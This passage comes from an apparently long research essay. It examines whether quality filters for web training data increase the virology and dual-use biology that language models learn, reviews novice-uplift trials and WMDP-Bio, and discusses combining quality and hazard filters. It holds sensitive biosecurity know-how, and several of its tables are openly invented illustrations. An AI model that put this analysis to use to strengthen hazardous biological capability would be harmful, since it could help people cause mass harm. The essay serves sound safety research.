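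The corpus has gone through only rule-based cleaning and neither quality filter, so it can serve as the "before" sample. Its developers at Essential AI also recorded the DCLM classifier's score for each page, so researchers would only have to add FineWeb-Edu's score. At the speed Penedo and colleagues achieved, scoring 10 million pages would take a few hours on a single H100 chip. If 0.1% of those pages were about virology, the resulting 10,000 pages would be enough to estimate an enrichment factor near 1 to within about 3%.

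Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had already used the same labelling model in *Data Darwinism* to sort scientific books and papers into nine disciplines, with biology and medicine as separate categories. They sorted web text from Nemotron-CC in the same way because they wanted to train a model that had seen no science. This did not require them to compare the disciplines before and after a quality filter.

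Virology would be harder to label than biology. Essential AI measured how well its labels matched those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). On random pages, agreement was 0.81 for the first two digits of the subject code but only 0.63 for all three. Even three digits may not be enough to identify virology, because the Dewey system uses a fourth digit to separate viruses from the rest of microbiology and puts viral diseases under medicine. Researchers would probably have to train a separate virology classifier and apply it to both fields.

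That classifier would need to be very accurate, because errors distort the measured share of rare subjects much more than that of common ones. Suppose virology makes up 0.1% of a corpus and a filter triples its share to 0.3%. If a classifier finds 90% of virology pages and wrongly labels just 0.1% of all other pages as virology, the measured share would rise from 0.19% to 0.37%, an enrichment factor of 1.9 instead of 3. Before filtering, more than half of the pages labeled virology would be about something else.

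Essential AI tested whether its mathematics label missed pages by choosing 42 web addresses whose pages people had judged to be at least 90% mathematical. The label caught 97.6% of the 12,835 pages from those addresses. Virologists could run the same test with virology sites. They would also have to read a random sample of the pages labelled as virology, because the pandemic led to many pages that mention a virus but are about travel, sport or the economy. Essential-Web's snapshots run from 2013 to 2024, so researchers could also check whether the results differ before and after 2020.

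The table shows what the results might look like, but all of its numbers are invented. In this example, the crawl contains 1,000 billion tokens and each classifier keeps 100 billion. Amounts are in billions of tokens, with enrichment factors in parentheses. Each subject includes the narrower ones below it.

| Subject | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu's classifier | DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
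| Biology | 10 | 4.0 (4.0) | 2.0 (2.0) |
| Microbiology | 2 | 0.7 (3.5) | 0.3 (1.5) |
| Virology | 1 | 0.25 (2.5) | 0.12 (1.2) |
| Introductory virology | 0.4 | 0.22 (5.5) | 0.08 (2.0) |
| Research-level virology | 0.6 | 0.03 (0.5) | 0.04 (0.7) |

In this example, both filters raise the share of virology but lower the share of research-level virology. FineWeb-Edu's 100 billion tokens would contain two and a half times as much virology as a random 100 billion, but only half as much research-level virology. Other results are just as possible. If FineWeb-Edu's classifier overrates academic-looking pages, as Hugging Face warns, it might keep 0.12 billion tokens of research-level virology instead of 0.03 billion. The enrichment factor for that row would then be 2.0, and research-level virology would gain share despite the classifier's school-level target.

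## Whether a larger share becomes more knowledge

Any increase in virology's share of the training data from a quality filter matters only if the model then learns more virology. Models trained on filtered text clearly do better on general knowledge exams, and part of the gain comes from the change in topics. But the scores combine dozens of subjects, so they don't show whether knowledge of virology improved. Experiments on memorisation suggest that the effect of a subject's larger share on what a model learns can range from none to large.

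### The results that made the filters standard

In 2024, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a grade-school science test, from 46% to 57%. Guessing yields 25% on MMLU, so the margin over guessing grew from 8 points to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best corpus for MMLU, needed about 300 billion. The models differed only in their training text, so the text must explain the difference in scores.

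The best-known result for DCLM is harder to interpret because the filter was only one part of how the model was trained. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much computing. The team had added code and mathematics datasets to the filtered web text. They also ran two separate annealing stages, of 200 and 270 billion tokens, on a mix of 30% mathematics and 70% DCLM text that had passed a stricter minimum score, and averaged the two resulting models.

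Leaked exam questions probably don't explain DCLM's scores. The DCLM team searched the corpus for MMLU questions that appeared together with an answer option, deleted the matches and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

They also compared the two corpora directly, using 7-billion-parameter models.

| Corpus | MMLU after 0.14 trillion tokens | MMLU after 0.28 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
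| FineWeb-Edu | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| DCLM | 38.3% | 50.8% |

DCLM's lead is surprising if science text raises MMLU scores, because FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours science more strongly. But the corpora also differ in how their developers extracted text and removed duplicates. Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to the same text and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the selections. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 34.3% on MMLU, compared with 33.4% for DCLM's and 30.3% for unfiltered text. DCLM's classifier achieved about three quarters of FineWeb-Edu's gain while increasing the share of science text much less.

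### How much of the gain comes from the mix

A filter can improve training text by changing the mix of subjects and formats, or by picking better pages within each category. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues worked out the mix that each filter produced, then built a new training set with the same proportions but chose pages at random within each category. The new set could therefore include pages that the filter would have rejected.

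The table shows the scores, with the proportion of the classifier's gain that each mixture recovered in parentheses.

| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 30.3 | 51.6 |
| **FineWeb-Edu's classifier** | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| Its topics, random pages | 32.5 (55%) | 52.4 (29%) |
| Its formats, random pages | 32.8 (63%) | 52.5 (33%) |
| Its topics and formats, random pages | 33.2 (73%) | 53.8 (84%) |
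| **DCLM's classifier** | 33.4 | 55.1 |
| Its topics, random pages | 31.5 (41%) | 51.8 (9%) |
| Its formats, random pages | 31.4 (35%) | 52.0 (16%) |
| Its topics and formats, random pages | 32.0 (56%) | 52.8 (35%) |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's gain can be obtained without judging the quality of individual pages. The gain from DCLM's classifier depends more on which pages it picks within a category. But the figures of 73% and 84% include the shift towards formats such as encyclopedia articles. Changing the topics alone recovers 55% of FineWeb-Edu's gain on MMLU, and a much smaller share of its average gain.

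These percentages are less precise than they look, because they are ratios of small differences. If the combined mixture had scored half a point higher or lower on MMLU, the 73% would have been about 85% or 60%.

The experiment may also understate the role of subject matter, because WebOrganizer's science category is so broad. If the classifier scores biology lessons higher than engineering notes, random selection within the category removes that advantage, and the resulting loss looks like an effect of page quality.

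Another of their experiments shows that adding science doesn't always help. They combined each classifier with a mixture optimised for MMLU and HellaSwag together, in which science makes up 25.5% of the text. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the share of science rose from 15.8% to 25.5%, but the MMLU score barely changed (34.3% to 34.2%). With DCLM's, the share of science tripled and the score rose by 0.4 points.

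One likely reason is that good science pages ran out. Science made up about a quarter of the 30-billion-token training set, or 7.7 billion tokens, and the whole corpus had only 8.2 billion tokens of it, so the classifier could reject very little. The mixture also halved the share of health text relative to FineWeb-Edu's selection, which may have lowered scores on medical questions.

### An exam that contains biology

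Wettig and colleagues also trained a model on random pages, mixed in the proportions they had optimised for MMLU alone. This mixture had 6.4 times the original share of science, 2.2 times that of health and 6.2 times that of academic writing. The model scored 33.2% on MMLU, the same as the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's implicit mixture. The educational classifier's mixture was therefore about as good for MMLU as one optimised directly for it. With the MMLU mixture, the HellaSwag score fell from 57.5% to 54.1%.

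The search was for mixtures that make correct answers to MMLU questions more predictable. Some of those questions are about virology, medical genetics and biology, so a developer who tunes a filter to MMLU is partly tuning it to biology, intentionally or not.

If all 57 subjects count equally, a ten-point improvement in virology raises the overall score by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to affect anyone's choice of filter. There is a stronger incentive to choose a filter that keeps scientific and medical text in general, since many subjects benefit from it. That filter would also keep virology pages because they resemble other useful pages.

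For the same reason, the overall score is a very poor measure of virology performance. For the four clearly biological subjects to account for all of FineWeb-Edu's four-point gain, each would have had to improve by 57 points, so the gain must be spread more widely. The virology score could have fallen by ten points without noticeably changing the overall score.

Scores for individual subjects or on WMDP-Bio would be much more informative, but none of the results above comes from WMDP-Bio. Hugging Face released the models from its tests, so researchers could test the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models on WMDP-Bio without training new ones. On the stricter version with 868 questions, the difference between two models that each score around 30% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of five points would be meaningful. On an MMLU subject with 100 questions, the standard error is about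 6.5 points, so only a very large gap would be meaningful.

Another test that needs little compute would remove the biology questions from MMLU and repeat the search for the best mixture. If the best shares of science and health barely changed, the biology questions would not be driving them. The original search used models of only 50 million parameters, and training 512 of them took about 360 hours on H100 chips.

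### How often a model must see a fact

Even a large increase in virology's share of the training data might not lead a model to remember more of it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues studied how a model's recall of facts depends on theProportion of training text that contains them in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They generated biographies of invented people, each with five random facts such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them with FineWeb-Edu. They counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words. Because the facts were random, a model could not work them out from anything else it knew.

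Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that when a model trains only on such biographies for long enough, the number of facts it stores grows in proportion to the model's size. Gu and colleagues instead found a threshold when they mixed the biographies with web text.

| Model size | Biographies | Share of training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | 10% to 25% | Almost none |
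| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | Above 30% | Rising steadily |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | Up to 30% | Almost none |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | 40% | 80% |

More training barely helped below the threshold. The smaller model still recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 20% of the text, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. The researchers found similar jumps in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

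They explain the threshold by competition for a model's limited capacity. A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. Suppose that storing a fact takes *c* bits of capacity and reduces the model's prediction error by *g* bits each time the fact comes up. If it comes up with frequency *f*, storing it lowers the average error more than using the same capacity for other text when

*f* × *g* / *c* > *λ*

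where *λ* is the reduction in average error from spending one more bit on the other text. Facts below this threshold are not worth their space, however long training lasts. A larger model has already captured the most useful patterns in ordinary text, so an extra bit spent there gains less. Its *λ* is therefore lower, and it can store rarer facts.

In this simplified picture, if a quality filter makes every fact in a subject *E* times as frequent and *λ* stays the same, the model gains the facts whose original frequency was between 1/*E* and 1 times the threshold. With an enrichment factor of 4, those are the facts that were between a quarter of the threshold and the threshold itself. The model would learn more common facts without the filter, and rarer ones stay below the threshold even with it.

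If this carries over to virology, a filter should make little difference to a large model's knowledge of how vaccines work, because the model would learn that from almost any web corpus. The filter should make the most difference to facts of intermediate rarity. Whether it helps the model learn highly specialised facts depends on whether it keeps the pages that contain them, and a filter that favours school-level material may reject many of those pages.

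The threshold is probably less sharp for real knowledge than for random biographies. Some facts about viruses appear on thousands of pages and others in a single paper, so different facts should cross the threshold at different points, and a model's knowledge of the field as a whole should grow gradually. Facts in biology also support one another, so they may take less capacity to store than an invented person's birthday. But Gu and colleagues did confirm one prediction of their theory on real facts from Wikipedia, that the required share falls as a power of the model's size.

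Their results also suggest that exam scores for small models could understate what a filter does to the models people actually use. A model with one or two billion parameters might show no gain in virology from a filter because the relevant facts are below its learning threshold, while a much larger model trained on the same text learns them.

### Why annealing and repetition may matter more

A subject's average share over a whole training run doesn't show how its text is distributed across the run. In an invented example, virology makes up 0.1% of the first 9.9 trillion tokens and 2% of the last 100 billion. The final stage raises virology's average share only from 0.1% to about 0.12%, even though virology is 20 times as common in that stage as before it.

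Gu and colleagues' results suggest that such concentration could matter. At a 40% share, the 70-million-parameter model recalled a noticeable number of facts after seeing each biography about 400 times. At a 20% share, it recalled almost none after about 3,000 exposures. Between shares of 80% and 40%, the training needed to reach a given level of recall was inversely proportional to the share. Below 40%, it grew much faster as the share fell. A model might therefore learn some facts in a short training stage with a high enough share, but fail to learn them in a long stage where the share is too low.

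This is an inference from experiments in which the share stayed constant throughout training. A short annealing stage may provide too few exposures, and the model begins it with its capacity already in use. But developers concentrate selected text at the end of training. DCLM's annealing stages used a stricter quality threshold than the rest of the run, and the proportion of documents with proxy knowledge was about twice as high in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing mix as in their web text. If part of the extra biology reaches a model through annealing, the implicit mixture of the main corpus does not fully show what the model learns.

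Repetition could matter for a similar reason. Gu and colleagues got a model to memorise more biographies by deleting some at random. The biographies' total share of the data stayed the same, so each remaining one appeared more often and more of them crossed the threshold. Adding more compact versions of the facts to the data also helped.

A quality filter may have a similar, unintended effect when a developer trains a model on the smaller corpus several times. The model may recall the remaining science pages better than it would have recalled any science page without the filter. A count of distinct virology pages would show a decrease but would not measure any improvement in recall.

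### Smaller gains in later work

More recent research suggests less benefit from these filters. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures based on RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. RefinedWeb is the less filtered comparison because it has had only rule-based cleaning. The table shows the average scores of the 1-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning.

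| Type of test | RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 54.3% | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| Common sense | 51.2% | 50.8% | 51.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 43.2% | 44.1% | 43.8% |

FineWeb-Edu led RefinedWeb on science by 2.5 points before fine-tuning and by 0.8 points after it. On the sentence tests, FineWeb-Edu went from 4.4 points behind to at least 0.8 points ahead. Given swings of that size, the remaining science lead is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

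The design probably makes the filter look less useful than it is. Web text made up only 25% to 65% of each mixture, and the rest was code and curated sources such as Wikipedia and research papers. If the shares Wettig and colleagues measured also apply here, switching to FineWeb-Edu would have raised the share of science in the average mixture by only about five percentage points. The curated sources supplied some science in every mixture. The RefinedWeb mixtures also used a different collection of code. The four science tests are mostly school-level, so they wouldn't detect a change in specialist biology.

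Still, large developers mix web text with curated sources and fine-tune their models. A filter's effect on the finished model could therefore be closer to Fan and colleagues' result than to the gains Penedo and colleagues measured on web text alone.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025; first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) examines what the improvement in exam scores from filters like DCLM's means. These filters learn to tell a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages. Developers often assume that they improve a model by making its training text more like the reference set. If so, the model should also get better at predicting the reference text.

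The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of text, using five reference sets, one of which combined the two sources that DCLM used. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on the easier part of ARC. But with every reference set except ARC itself, the models got better at predicting the reference text only up to a point, then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

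This happens because such a classifier compares the reference set with the web. It gives its highest scores to the pages least like ordinary web text, so reference text that resembles the web has little influence on the selection. The researchers checked this by dividing KnowledgePile, a reference set of knowledge-rich web text, into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The high-scoring groups were also the most similar to ARC's questions.

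On this account, the filters help mainly by removing bad text and favouring text that resembles exams. The researchers also used one filtered corpus as the reference for a second round of filtering. A model trained on the top 1% of the second selection scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the reference corpus.

They did not test FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned from ratings and has no reference set. The implicit-mixture experiment is better evidence that the change in subjects matters for that classifier. Both studies suggest that much of the gain from DCLM's classifier has causes other than the change in subjects.

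A model could therefore score higher on biology questions after filtering and still be worse at predicting specialist biology text. Researchers could test this by measuring the perplexity of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data on virology papers, separately from their exam scores.

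## When biological knowledge is hazardous

Even if a model learns more biology because of a quality filter, the risk depends on which biology it learns. "Biology content" covers school lessons on cells, research papers on viruses and instructions for causing harm. It sometimes also includes laboratory skills, which people mostly learn by practice.

### Four kinds of biology content

| Kind | What it covers | General example |
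|---|---|---|
| General biology | Facts and concepts that schools and universities teach | How a virus copies itself inside a cell |
| Dual-use biology | Specialist knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses | Why some viruses spread more easily than others |
| Operational instructions | Steps towards a particular harmful goal, complete enough to follow | A working plan for producing a dangerous pathogen |
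| Practical skill | Abilities that people learn by doing and rarely write down | Judging by eye whether cells are healthy |

Li, Pan and colleagues based WMDP-Bio on a similar scale with three levels: general biology, which they wanted models to keep; expert-level virology, which they tested; and weapons information, which they left out of the test. They hoped that a model without the expert-level knowledge would also be unable to help with weapons.

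Researchers often call practical skill tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three forms of it. Somatic knowledge is muscle memory, communal knowledge belongs to a team, and "weak" tacit knowledge is judgment that experts could write down but usually don't.

A text filter can do little to increase a model's hands-on skill, but it could increase the amount of expert judgment in the corpus. Scientists sometimes explain in online forums why an experiment failed, and DCLM's classifier favours the question-and-answer format. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this material the classifier keeps.

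### Where the WMDP authors drew the line

Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to erase dual-use biology from models while preserving general biology, so they collected papers on both from PubMed. The "forget" set has 24,453 papers by O'Brien and colleagues' count, including those that Li and Pan's team used to write exam questions. The "retain" set has 66,360 papers from across general biology. It excludes papers in the forget set and papers that matched keywords for the exam's topics.

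This procedure labels whole papers, so if one paragraph of a paper inspired a question, the paper's harmless introduction is in the forget set too. A harmless virology paper that matches a keyword may be in neither set. A classifier trained only on these papers would therefore have few examples of harmless virology and might learn to recognise the subject instead of the danger. Outsiders can't easily check how the team sorted the papers, because it did not publish the keyword list or say which paper each question came from.

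The choice of topics also required judgment. Of the exam's 1,520 biology questions, 345 concern viruses that researchers use to deliver genes into cells. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this work has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy. They included the topic because they thought wide public access to the details would have little value and could do harm, though a gene therapy researcher might reasonably disagree.

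The team used keywords to sort whole papers at the harmless end of the scale, but took more care over the boundary between dual-use biology and sensitive information. They removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two further experts checked each biology question.

*SHRED* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge from models, tested whether the exam's answers come from the forget set. For 92.9% of WMDP-Bio questions, at least one longer word from the correct answer appeared in the set, but many of these matches were coincidental, as expected in a collection of thousands of papers. The paper concludes that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions, including those on cybersecurity, depend on knowledge outside the forget sets. Erasing everything in the forget set might therefore not erase what the exam tests.

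O'Brien and colleagues used this line when they built their filter for DCLM's text. They kept a technical term in their keyword list if at least 40% of its occurrences across the two sets were in papers from the forget set, so up to 60% could be in general biology papers. A published sample of the list includes types of immune cells, vaccines and ordinary laboratory supplies. A page about vaccination could easily contain two such terms.

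### Quality and hazard on separate axes

A quality classifier estimates how well a page teaches or how much it resembles a good answer, while hazard depends on what a reader could do with the content. The table rates five kinds of page for quality and hazard. The ratings are judgments based on how the classifiers work; nobody has measured them.

| Page | Chance of passing a quality filter | Hazard |
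|---|---|---|
| School lesson on how viruses replicate | High | Very low |
| Public-health page on avoiding infection | Medium to high | Very low |
| Review article on a pathogen | Uncertain | Low to moderate, because it gathers scattered findings |
| Laboratory methods section | Low to medium | Usually low, but high for a few procedures |
| Badly written extremist page | Low | Harmful intent, but technical content that may be thin or wrong |

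The school lesson and the review article could both score well, although the review is more useful to someone planning harm. The methods section and the extremist page could both score badly, for different reasons, but the methods section may still pass FineWeb-Edu's filter if it follows a clear introduction.

The format of a text can also change its quality score without changing its hazard. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite each forget paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. They labelled every version as proxy knowledge so that their hazard classifier would detect the same content outside scientific journals. A quality classifier would probably score the lecture higher than the original paper.

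Quality and hazard can still be correlated. If *h* is a page's hazard, *k* is 1 for pages that the filter keeps and 0 for the rest, and *r* is the fraction of pages it keeps, then

average hazard of kept pages = average hazard of all pages + Cov(*h*, *k*) / *r*

The covariance is positive if the filter tends to keep the more hazardous pages and negative if it tends to reject them. But a single average can hide a rise in one risk and a fall in another.

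A filter could make a model less likely to repeat extremist material but more knowledgeable about specialist virology. In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 pages, 50 are extremist and 50 cover dual-use biology. A filter keeps 1,000 pages, including one extremist page and ten dual-use pages. The extremist share falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, while the dual-use share doubles from 0.5% to 1%. If all these pages count as equally hazardous, the total hazardous share barely changes, from 1% to 1.1%.

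### The argument that quality filters add to danger

Someone who believes that quality filters make biological attacks more likely has to defend five premises:

1. A quality filter increases the biology that a model learns.
2. Specialist understanding rests on textbook knowledge, so a model that knows more of the basics can give more help with dangerous work.
3. A malicious novice could not get the same help from the public web.
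4. Lack of knowledge is a large part of what stops such a person.
5. The added danger outweighs the benefits to medicine and defence.

There is good evidence that filters increase how much models learn about science in general, but the evidence for virology is indirect. The other premises concern the possible effects of knowledge once a model has it.

### From textbook to specialist knowledge

The second premise is intuitive. Nobody can follow a paper on viral proteins without knowing what a protein is, and a model that has learned the basics well may need fewer examples to learn specialist material. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices may lack the background to notice a model's wrong advice or ask useful follow-up questions. A model that teaches this background well might also help them use its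 other advice.

But textbook knowledge doesn't supply the specialist facts. Li, Pan and colleagues erased proxy knowledge from models and showed that a model can keep most of its general biology knowledge and still do little better than guessing on WMDP-Bio. They did not test whether a model that is weak in general biology could learn specialist biology equally well.

General knowledge could become more useful if the model can look up specialist text. O'Brien and colleagues used abstracts from the forget set to create 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Their models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract, so a model can use specialist facts it never learned in training. But because the answers were easy to find in the abstracts, the test required reading comprehension more than deep understanding of biology.

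### Whether public knowledge is enough

One objection is that textbooks and research papers are already public. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the exam's topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. If so, a model adds little for someone willing to search.

Researchers test this by giving one group of novices internet access and another group internet access plus AI models. They call the second group's improvement over the first "uplift". These studies measure a whole model's effect, and how much of that effect comes from a quality filter is unknown. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to give novices models that differ only in how their developers filtered the training text.

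In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied biology tasks that can be done on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between doing tasks with language models and without them. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly completed one task each, with or without models. The tasks came from eight biology benchmarks, and the longest took up to 13 hours.

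Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had no AI help and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices.

This is good evidence for the third premise, because both groups could search the same public web. Information can be public and still be hard for a newcomer to find, understand and apply. However, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. Some participants may have passed on a model's answers without understanding them, which would help them much less in a laboratory.

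The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect on planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* (2025), non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology task as those with only internet access. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that model-generated protocols have proved feasible in a laboratory, and that models exceed its expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60%.

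### Knowledge or skill as the bottleneck

The fourth premise is harder to defend, because a novice with a good plan still has to carry it out. According to a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues tested whether scores like this translate into help in the laboratory.

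The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, including growing cells.

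| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attendees | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the difference among regular attendees is statistically significant. Participants with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

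The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks because so few people completed them. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggest that text was poorly suited to helping the participants. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, and participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. A video can show careful handling, which is hard to describe in words.

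Other researchers think bad advice explains much of the failure. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one core task. The task began with choosing materials, which a person could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which seemed to show a lack of manual skill.

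According to the notebooks, many of the 56 participants requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% for all 56. The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, so better advice might not have raised the others to the same rate. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do with current models.

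This reanalysis supports the view that better models would help novices more, but it doesn't show that quality filters would have the same effect. Choosing the materials required a careful comparison of genetic sequences, and more textbook explanations in the training data would not necessarily make a model better at that comparison.

Jia and colleagues argue that people overrate the skill barrier. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected, but very few in either group completed the whole sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

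Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that relying on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. One of their examples, an extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses, shows that a determined individual can acquire difficult practical skills. But biology poses different problems, such as keeping cells alive and uncontaminated.

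By contrast, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI risk put too much weight on knowledge that people can write down. A weapons programme also has to connect many stages of work and sustain an organisation that can carry them out. None of the novice studies tested these abilities. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and its supplies, and let them work on each task separately.

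Li, Pan and colleagues address the objection that something other than knowledge is the main obstacle to causing harm. They reply that automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to obtain, that some knowledge helps people get around such obstacles, and that knowing about more dangerous pathogens raises the potential harm even if other obstacles remain. The last point applies much more to specialist knowledge than to school biology.

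Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system in Shanghai in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments with DNA. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and fix some equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. The study does not show that a novice could use such a system for dangerous work. But if similar laboratories become widely available, lack of knowledge would make up more of the remaining barrier to such work.

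### Medicine and defence

The fifth premise requires weighing the added danger against the benefits of the same knowledge to patients, students and researchers. For general biology, the benefits are large and the added danger is probably very small. Large models would learn most general biology without a filter, and a malicious novice could learn it from a school textbook.

The balance is less clear for dual-use biology. Vaccine developers need to know how viruses evade the immune system, but the same knowledge could help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues think that some subjects, such as the history of biological weapons programmes, are mainly useful for attack. They argue that a model could lose this knowledge without becoming much worse at general biology or at helping to develop countermeasures.

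For knowledge that defenders do need, they propose giving the public a model without it and letting approved users, such as virology researchers, use the full version. The developer would then have to verify who those users are and what they intend to do. This arrangement could preserve many of the benefits of specialist virology, but it would be a poor way to handle general biology, which millions of students and patients use.

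## Combining a quality filter with a hazard filter

To teach a model general biology but not dangerous specialist facts, a developer can filter the training text twice, once for quality and once for hazard. Experiments on small and medium-sized models suggest that this removes much of the specialist knowledge with modest downsides. Researchers disagree about whether it would be enough for the largest models, which can also look facts up.

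### Two thresholds

The joint rule is to keep a page if

*q* ≥ *Q* and *h* < *H*

where *q* is the page's quality score, *h* is its hazard score, and *Q* and *H* are thresholds that the developer chooses. The order of the two filters doesn't affect which pages survive, but it affects the cost. If the quality filter runs first and keeps 9% of the text, as FineWeb-Edu's does, the hazard classifier has to read only that 9%.

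The invented numbers below describe the biology pages in a small crawl, with hazard scores from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the number of harmless pages kept, then the number of hazardous ones.

| Minimum quality | No hazard filter | *H* = 0.5 | *H* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* = 2 | 2,400 / 100 | 2,340 / 35 | 2,000 / 5 |
| *Q* = 3 | 950 / 50 | 920 / 15 | 700 / 2 |

With *Q* at 3, a hazard threshold of 0.5 removes 35 hazardous pages and 30 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 removes 13 more hazardous pages but also 220 more harmless ones, about 17 for each hazardous page. The 0.5 threshold removes fewer harmless pages per hazardous one because pages with very high hazard scores are mostly hazardous, while the lower threshold also removes many pages that only resemble hazardous ones.

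Raising the quality threshold is a poor way to remove hazardous pages. Without a hazard filter, raising *Q* from 2 to 3 halves the number of hazardous pages, but it also removes 1,450 harmless ones, and the hazardous share rises from 4% to 5%. A lenient quality threshold with a strict hazard threshold leaves 2,000 harmless biology pages and 5 hazardous ones, compared with 920 and 15 for a strict quality threshold with a lenient hazard threshold, but the average quality is lower.

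Where to set *H* depends on how much worse it is to keep a hazardous page than to lose a harmless one. Suppose that *h* is the true probability that a page is hazardous, that keeping a hazardous page does damage *D*, and that losing a harmless page costs *B*. Removing the page is worthwhile if *h* × *D* > (1 − *h*) × *B*, which means

*h* > *B* / (*B* + *D*)

If a hazardous page does 20 times as much damage as a harmless page does good, the hazard threshold *H* should be 1/21, or about 0.05. Clear writing probably increases both the damage and the good, since clarity makes harmful and harmless content equally easier to learn. If both increase in proportion, the same *H* is right at every level of quality. Otherwise, a developer would do better to vary *H* with the quality score.

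### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of combining a quality filter with a hazard filter. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, which had already passed a quality filter, plus 50 billion tokens for annealing. Their hazard filter flagged documents with a keyword list, then checked them with a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small model built to analyse text rather than generate it.

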